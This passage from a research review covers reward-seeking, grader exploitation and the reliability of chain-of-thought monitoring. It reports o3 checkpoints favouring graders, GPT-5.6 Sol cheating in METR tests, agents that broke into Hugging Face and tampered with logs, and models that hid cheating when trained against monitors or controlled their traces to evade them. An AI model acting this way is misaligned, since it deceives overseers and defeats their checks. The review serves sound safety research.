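| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents. So it broke its promise most of the time by default, and believing that the leadership wanted honesty changed little. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate substantially, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second test, on falsifying reports, also showed a small gap between the two sets of documents early in training and a large one late.

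Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the trend. At equal trace lengths, the late checkpoint still had the larger gap. Its traces also mentioned the fictional preferences more often, which accounts for part of the gap's growth, and nearly all of these mentions concerned the grader. The gap still grew among samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, but on ten of the task sets, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples met that condition.

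A simpler version of the experiment, which states the preferences in the prompt, did not reproduce the trend. Like the version that used documents, it recovered preferences that the researchers had planted, and both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader. But the late checkpoint did not consistently lean further than the early one. The researchers' explanation is that a stated conflict looks like a test, and that the late checkpoint then reasons about what the tester wants.

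That explanation is plausible, but it depends partly on the team's expectation that reward-seeking would grow. Only the document method confirmed this, and the team had to adjust that method extensively before it gave reliable results. The trend also comes from a single training run, and the team did not repeat the fine-tuning for each setting. Applying a fixed recipe to a second run would be a much stronger test.

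The researchers tested GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, only with preferences stated in the prompt. It sided with the grader when the conflict appeared in the developer's instructions. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the gap was +19 points against the leadership and +40 against users. Adding a one-line tag that encourages a model to look for a hidden purpose changed these gaps to −9 and −5. In one trace, GPT-5.5 wrote that the grader's preference might be a "trap". The model clearly responds to information about graders in its prompt, but the researchers reject this version of the method for ranking models, so these results can't show whether GPT-5.5 is more reward-seeking than o3.

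This sensitivity was greater in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks with tests they learned to cheat. On the list-building style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the training had produced something more general than those specific cheats. Separating the effect of cheating from that of extra reinforcement learning would take a third model, trained on the same tasks with sound tests.

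In work that Højmark and colleagues cite, Anthropic probed Claude Fable 5 and found that its activations distinguished training tasks that were easier to exploit from those that were harder. Steering the activations against the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. This suggests that the model uses the representation to score well, which a probe that only predicts correctness can't show. The drop in reward is weaker evidence than the change in behavior, because steering can also damage a model's performance in general.

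### Whether reward is the goal

None of this explains why a model would come to follow its grader. It may have acquired a goal, such as high reward for its own sake, or some other aim that it protects by appearing well behaved. A rival explanation, the "demand characteristics" hypothesis, needs no such goal. In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and behave accordingly. Applied to language models, the argument has four steps:

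1. Pretraining text describes reward models, reinforcement learning and alignment tests, so a model starts out knowing roughly how developers train and test it.
2. Something in a task resembles those descriptions, and the model guesses what the grader is looking for.
3. Because no grader is perfect, a good guess sometimes earns more than simply doing the task.
4. Reinforcement learning then makes traces with such guesses more common.

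Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued more generally in 2022 against treating reward as a trained model's goal. He argued that reward acts on a model from outside, by strengthening whatever computation led to it, and that this does not make the model pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues accept part of this, noting that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward.

Some late o3 traces explicitly refer to reward. In one, the model discusses how to "maximize final reward". The trace doesn't show whether thinking about reward is a learned technique or an end in itself for that checkpoint, because either could lead the model to mention reward.

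The o3 results also fit both accounts. The model didn't talk about alignment evaluations during capability tests, which is what we would expect if cues prompted such talk. But a model that was strategically protecting a goal would also have little reason to discuss alignment evaluations while solving engineering problems. Sandbagging QA is just as ambiguous. A model that wants to be deployed faces a conflict only when high scores block deployment, and that version of the test also looks more like a published test for deliberate underperformance. The promise-breaking experiment shows that beliefs about the grader affect behavior, but it doesn't separate the two motives, because reward-seeking is defined to cover both.

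Better evidence would come from tasks with no sign of evaluation, or from telling the model credibly that nobody will score its work. If grader reasoning is a response to cues, it should become rare under these conditions. A model with its own goal might keep pursuing that goal, or might reason that the setup is a trick.

While a grader is present, the model's motive makes little difference to exploitation, because either way the model selects the candidate it expects to score well. The motive matters more once supervision ends. A model that behaved well only to protect another aim would then have no reason to continue, whereas a habit of guessing what a grader wants might have no effect.

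### Cheating in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

Successful hacking was rare in o3's training, but it was common enough in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to spoil an estimate of the model's time horizon. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, was trying to estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some cases it obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

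The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting a cheat as a failure can underrate the model, which might have been able to solve the task without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

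This is direct evidence that a frontier model exploits evaluators, but it reveals less about how the model finds the exploits. METR had access to the model's raw traces and observed much reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not publish how often such reasoning preceded cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often the model cheats.

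METR found the openness of the misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports, however, that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The newer model may be thinking about tests less, or just writing about them less.

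The evaluation was also not fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept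 their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked, according to METR's findings as reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The o3 traces contain guesses about hidden tests and unseen evaluators, whereas these agents apparently looked for information about how their scorer actually worked.

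The agents harmed Hugging Face through actions they took before any answer was final, and the bound on in-trace search does not cover those actions. Once an agent posted a discovery, hundreds of others could build on it, so counting the candidates in one trace would greatly underestimate how much the agents searched.

The motive is inferred from transcripts, and noze reports that 7% of those examined were spoofed. OpenAI also controlled the investigators' access and defined the period they studied, although METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted.

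METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants them to determine whether developers can trace the misbehavior to particular reinforcement learning runs that reinforced it. The o3 checkpoints and the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol cannot answer this question because neither includes a matched model trained with better graders. Yan and Hewitt had a matched comparison in their small experiments, which trained the same starting model on a true reward and on a flawed one. For a frontier model, a developer could return to a saved checkpoint, fix the known flaws in the graders, and repeat part of the training. It could then compare how often the two versions reason about graders, how much they respond to changed beliefs, and how often they cheat.

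## Evidence on whether search in the trace can be monitored

After retraining a model with better graders, a developer can compare how often the old and new versions reason about the graders only if that reasoning appears in the trace.

Best-of-N gives an auditor N candidates and N scores. When the scores come from a reward model, there is no record of why one candidate beat another. A choice that a network makes in its activations leaves no readable record. A search in a trace can record both the candidates and the reasons for choosing among them. In the Game of 24, for example, a reader might find this reason for choosing an invalid answer: "this leaves out an eight, but the check will pass it".

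But outcome training reinforces high-scoring traces whether or not they contain those words. The model has to work out that 8 × (7 − 4) equals 24, and writing the calculation down helps, but the model can report the expression without mentioning the check.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) gives a reason to expect explanations anyway. A model that learned from human text reasons most easily in human language. If it writes that a task looks hard and that it might skip some tests, it becomes more likely to skip them than to attempt an honest fix. Writing the plan down therefore helps the model carry it out, and training can reinforce the plan along with the exploit.

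### What a monitor gains from reading the trace

Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o monitor a stronger reasoning model, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, while that model trained on programming tasks. The model earned reward when its code passed the tests, and it learned two tricks that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the test framework skip them. Both tricks leave recognizable strings in the code, so the researchers could later search for those strings and check which uses of the tricks the monitor had caught.

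| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| The same, plus the trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the trace cut the share of missed cases from 40% to 5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that contained one of the two tricks, which understates the monitors' accuracy because they also flagged other misbehavior. GPT-4o was much worse at programming than the model it monitored, and even the smaller GPT-4o-mini detected some of the cheating.

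The 95% figure applies only to tricks simple enough for a text search to find. The monitor also flagged rarer exploits, such as decompiling a leftover file that contained the reference solution. The researchers knew of few programming hacks it had missed, but had not looked for them systematically.

### Putting the monitor into the reward

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on tasks that let it edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed once they undid its changes to the tests. A GPT-4o monitor read only the trace. With an ordinary outcome reward, the model cheated more and more. By halfway through training, the same monitor caught nearly every case because the model's traces stated its plans more openly.

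The researchers then trained another copy that earned reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This copy wrote more honest solutions and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. The copy described ordinary debugging in its traces and then edited a test to make it pass. Once the monitor's verdict counts towards the reward, the monitor becomes part of the outer evaluator, and a model can avoid triggering it either by not cheating or by not writing about cheating.

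The cheat required little reasoning, and a monitor with access to the model's actions might have detected the edited tests. The experiment therefore does not show that a model could hide a complicated exploit in the same way.

Baker and colleagues also used the same monitor as an outside filter, drawing up to 32 samples and keeping the first one it accepted. Early in training, the copy trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions than the ordinary model without cheating more. From about a quarter of the way through, cheating among the copy's accepted outputs rose quickly, while the ordinary model's rate stayed low. In this experiment, filtering outputs with the monitor did less damage than training against it, because the filtered policy kept writing down its plans.

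The filter took a lot of sampling. By the middle of training, the ordinary model often produced no acceptable output in 32 attempts. Cheats also make up a larger share of the outputs a filter accepts as cheating spreads. Suppose a filter catches 95% of cheats and accepts every honest solution. Cheats would then make up about 7% of accepted outputs if 60% of all outputs were cheats, and about 71% if 98% were.

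Baker and colleagues recommend against applying strong optimization pressure to the trace, even if the resulting models are somewhat weaker or cost more to run. Their result also counts against Kidd's early hope that supervising the reasoning would be safer than rewarding outcomes, because penalizing suspicious thoughts is a form of process supervision, and in this experiment it made the trace less informative.

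### Indirect pressure on the trace

Training can change the trace even when the reward doesn't depend on it. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to keep certain things out of its answers may also keep them out of its traces. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, researchers have observed this spillover.

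Length penalties put more direct pressure on the trace. Long traces cost money, so companies have a reason to penalize length, and a model trained to write shorter traces may do more of its reasoning in its activations. A company that shows traces to users also has a reason to train them to comply with its usage policies, and a model trained that way may stop writing down a harmful intention that it still acts on. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary by another model instead. But if users choose between answers partly based on the summaries, and the company trains on those choices, the training still puts some pressure on the trace.

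Even using a monitor to find bugs puts a little pressure on the trace. Suppose a model exploits two flaws but writes about only one. If the developer repairs only the flaw that the monitor reveals, exploiting the other still earns reward. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI repaired its training environments this way, though they had found no evidence of harm.

Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit the habit of writing uninformative traces even if its own training put no pressure on its traces.

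### Traces graded by accident

OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that LLM judges used in the reinforcement learning of several recent models had been able to read reasoning traces they were not supposed to grade. It found this by building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training runs. Staff at Redwood Research read a draft of the investigation, and OpenAI added information in response to their questions.

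For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training trajectories. OpenAI offered evidence that the exposure did little harm. Access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same monitorability score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

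The reviewer at Redwood Research wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have raised. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but a small, specific one could have escaped notice. Suppose 0.1% of the affected traces mentioned a misaligned goal and the grader marked down only those. Those traces would make up 0.0015% of all trajectories (the review gives a figure ten times higher), too few to change the average scores. The model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while its traces remained as informative as before on everything the monitorability tests measure.

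Whether so little pressure could have this effect depends on the scale of training, which OpenAI keeps confidential. As a rough guess, the review supposes a run of ten trillion tokens in which seeing the trace changed 1% of the affected grades. The pressure would then be comparable to that from 1.5 billion tokens of training directly on the trace, which could exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines. In OpenAI's own experiments, the properties it measured did not change, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. But a model's willingness to mention a bad goal might change faster than those properties.

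The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the models had learned to suppress such statements. If they had, the traces would probably still show a harmful action while the model was planning it, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had a bad goal.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three incidents from the company's disclosures. A technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of its training, and a miscommunication exposed Opus 4's traces. The 8% is about five times OpenAI's 1.5%, but these shares are a poor measure of the training pressure on the traces, which also depends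 on how their content affected the graders' scores.

Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover and inheritance from older models affect monitorability more than these accidents did. A company that stopped every accidental exposure could still end up with uninformative traces.

### Scoring monitorability

A monitor that reads a trace can fail to predict some property of the behavior because the trace lacks the necessary information or because the information is in a form the monitor can't read. Baker and colleagues call the first a failure of faithfulness with respect to that property and the second a failure of legibility. If a monitor succeeds, the trace was both faithful and legible. If every available monitor fails, either problem could be the cause, since a better monitor might have succeeded.

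OpenAI's monitorability scores come from a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. As OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it, a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did. Some tests change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took on a problem with few valid solutions, or whether the output has a measurable property, such as cheating. The score, called g-mean², is

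(share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases correctly left alone)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues reported averages of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for frontier models, which corresponds to 84% to 89% accuracy on each kind of case.

A score in that range can still mean many false alarms. If the monitor correctly classifies 89% of hacks and 89% of other outputs, and one output in 1,000 is a hack, fewer than 1% of the outputs it flags are hacks.

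In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a language model to rate each trace. The model judges whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. The researchers present the method as a measure of how readable traces are by default and warn that it can't replace tests with models that are trying to mislead.

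A readable trace may still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose three tests for this. They remove the trace, reword it, or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated task, and measure how probable the model's original answer remains in each case. The table shows how they expect each test to affect that probability.

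| Kind of trace | Trace removed | Trace reworded | Unrelated text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy: the meaning of the words matters | Falls | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Encoded: the wording carries a private code | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Internalized: the model computes while writing, but the words don't matter | Falls | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
| Post-hoc: the model settled on the answer first | Stays about the same | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

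To check the tests, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to show each fault on three kinds of puzzle. Removing the trace identified the post-hoc models, rewording it identified the encoded ones, and replacing it identified the internalized ones. The signals appeared at different points in training, and on one puzzle the signal from rewording later faded.

These were easy cases. The team made the post-hoc models by giving them the answer in the prompt, so the trace was unnecessary by design. A real model that guesses its answer early may still rely on the trace a little. The scores are also hard to read on their own. If p is the probability of the answer with the trace and p′ the probability without it, the score for necessity is

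(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

A score near 1 means the answer depends heavily on the trace. But with p = 0.99 and p′ = 0.95, the formula gives 0.67, although the model would almost certainly give the same answer without the trace. The team avoids part of this problem by comparing each model with an earlier version of itself. This comparison assumes the earlier version was healthy.

These tests are further limited for in-trace search because they treat the trace as a single unit. Removing the working on a Game of 24 puzzle would make the answer much less likely, so the trace would pass as necessary. But the test would not show whether the model had left out its reason for choosing one expression over another.

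### Influences the trace never mentions

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) measures how often models omit something that changed their answer. Duzan and Cooper Stickland added an irrelevant detail to a task, such as a remark that one of two airlines had been criticized over its labor practices. In one version the detail was a casual aside, and in the other the prompt told the model to act on the detail and conceal having done so. They told a GPT-5-based monitor exactly which detail to look for, then counted how often it detected the influence when the model's behavior had changed.

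| Task | Told to act on it and conceal it | Casual aside | Casual aside, with a prompt to focus on relevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings, such as essay grades | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Choice of programming library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

Models revealed the influence more often when instructed to hide it than when given no such instruction. Following an instruction takes some thought, which appears in the trace, while a casual remark can shift a choice without any thought. A fourth test used examples whose correct answers always appeared in the same position. The monitor detected the influence of this pattern in an average of 5% of the answers the pattern changed for six of the seven models, and in 75% for Grok 3 Mini.

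The last column of the table shows a risk for developers who might try to reduce bias by prompting a model to judge by price and convenience. On the everyday choices, this prompt barely reduced how often the aside changed the answer, but it removed most of the remaining mentions of the aside.

The Claude models' results come from summaries of their traces, because Anthropic does not release the full text through its public interface. The summaries might have omitted some influences that appeared in the full traces. But the other models' full traces showed the same pattern.

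Earlier results support the same conclusion. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

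Counting mentions may be too strict a test of faithfulness, however. Exame also cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model never names it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful under other measures. A monitor might then detect the hint's influence from the steps, but only if it can compare them with what the model would have written without the hint.

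A flaw in a grader can influence a model much as a casual aside can. If training has made an exploit habitual, the model needs no instruction to use it and may not need to reason about it. This fits Yan and Hewitt's finding that a monitor missed most of the hacks learned from flawed rewards.

### The dispute over legibility

Demski warned in 2024 that outcome training would reward any text that improves the answer, whatever it means in English. People who think this is already happening cite o3, whose traces on hard science questions used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as web text does. An increase of that size would take a word from once in ten million words to about once in 170. Others have objected that the odd passages in circulation are cherry-picked, but that objection applies less to word counts. The odd words were also more common on those science questions than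 in tests for scheming, so a developer who read only the traces from the scheming tests would have underestimated the problem.

By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that training on verifiable rewards can make a model's reasoning better match its behavior, even when that isn't a goal of the training. It tracks g-mean² during the training of two models and counts only tests in which the added hint changes the output in at least 5% of cases. Baker and colleagues' ordinary model also became easier to monitor during training, and the frontier models Emmons and colleagues tested were readable after far more reinforcement learning than most academic experiments use.

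The two sides are partly measuring different things, since a monitor can sometimes predict cheating from a trace full of odd words, and a trace in perfect English can omit the reason for an answer. Emmons and colleagues also rely on a language model to judge what a person could follow, and the model may understand strange wording better than a person would. The effect of outcome training on legibility seems to differ between models and to depend on what else is in the reward, so the evidence does not support the claim that such training always makes traces illegible, or that traces stay readable without deliberate effort.

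### Whether a hard search has to be written down

A more promising argument for monitoring is that some tasks need more dependent steps than the network can carry out in one pass, so it cannot do them without the trace. Duzan and Cooper Stickland report that another 2025 study, by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, found this pattern. Once acting on a hint required several steps of arithmetic, the hint influenced answers only when it appeared in the trace.

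Duzan and Cooper Stickland tried the same idea with their airlines. They split the damaging fact into a chain and scattered the links through the prompt. One company held the airline's licence, another handled its baggage, and so on to the last, which had withheld overtime pay. The monitor's detection rate on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 6% to 76%, but for Grok 3 Mini only from 31% to 33%. So even when the model had to reason in text to connect the facts, the monitor missed about half the cases.

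Hard search often meets the condition, but this depends on the number of dependent steps, as in Qin and colleagues' comparison of Sudoku with Countdown. A model that has to discover a complicated exploit by trying ideas, reading error messages and revising its plan will probably do much of that work in the trace.

But the model only has to write down what later steps depend on, which in the Game of 24 includes the values of the expressions it has tried. The decision to report 8 × (7 − 4) despite the missing eight is a single short judgement that the network could make without writing anything. An auditor might therefore see every candidate and still not learn why the model chose the one it did, although seeing the candidates is enough for the bound on in-trace search.

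Training can also amortize the search, so that an exploit that once took pages of reasoning to find becomes the model's first proposal and the trace contains no search. This is not inevitable, since the model that Baker and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward kept announcing its cheating even when cheating had become routine. But because it can happen, traces from early in training, when an exploit is still new to the model, may reveal more than the finished model's traces.

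The boundary also depends on how capable the model is. Most of the models in the airline experiment had to reason in text once chains reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until chains reached fifteen.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, has moved that boundary further. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra can do many more tasks without a trace than its predecessors, including tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can complete without a trace may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

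On the Guan suite, a monitor that read only the trace did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter traces, which more often lacked the evidence or were empty. The gap narrowed when the traces were long, as expected if an influence appears in the trace mainly when the model needs to reason about it. On two sets of tests, on destructive actions and on patients' opinions in health questions, Astra scored lower even with long traces. Its answers shifted with the added information, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of that information.

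Wording also mattered on impossible programming tasks, where Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it was bypassing a requirement. OpenAI does not read this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. By contrast, monitors that read only actions scored higher on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a few tests, the gain came because Astra's final answers cited the added information more often, but OpenAI considers some of the other gains meaningless. Monitors with access to everything generally did worse.

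Astra can also control what it writes in its trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of this ability as reassuring. In the test, a model must solve a problem while obeying an instruction about its trace, such as using only lowercase letters. With traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When testers tell Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeds. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitoring in some tests.

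The cause is still unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on its traces, so this is not a repeat of the experiment by Baker and colleagues. Astra's control over its traces increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and it increased as Astra became better at working without a trace.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a later OpenAI study by Pachocki and colleagues (2026), looked for causes at several stages of development. Base models that predict text better can do more without a trace, as can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become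 harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

Architecture is the most contentious of these factors. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, which can pass the same token through the network's layers repeatedly and so do more computation per written word. OpenAI does not think changes in architecture explain Astra's greater control over its traces. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until none of the reasoning was readable. That would be the last design on a list Kokotajlo drew up in 2024, and he has urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

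AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release testing of models, warning in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

One recent test reversed the main result from 2025. Exame reports that AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor records of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security setting. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full trace. Plausible justifications in the traces may have misled the monitor, much as the Llama policy's self-praise swayed its judges. Another possible explanation, raised by AISI, is that models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's models, so AISI could not check whether another company's model would have done better.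 OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the decline, so developers can't yet use the result to estimate how often a trace will mislead a monitor.
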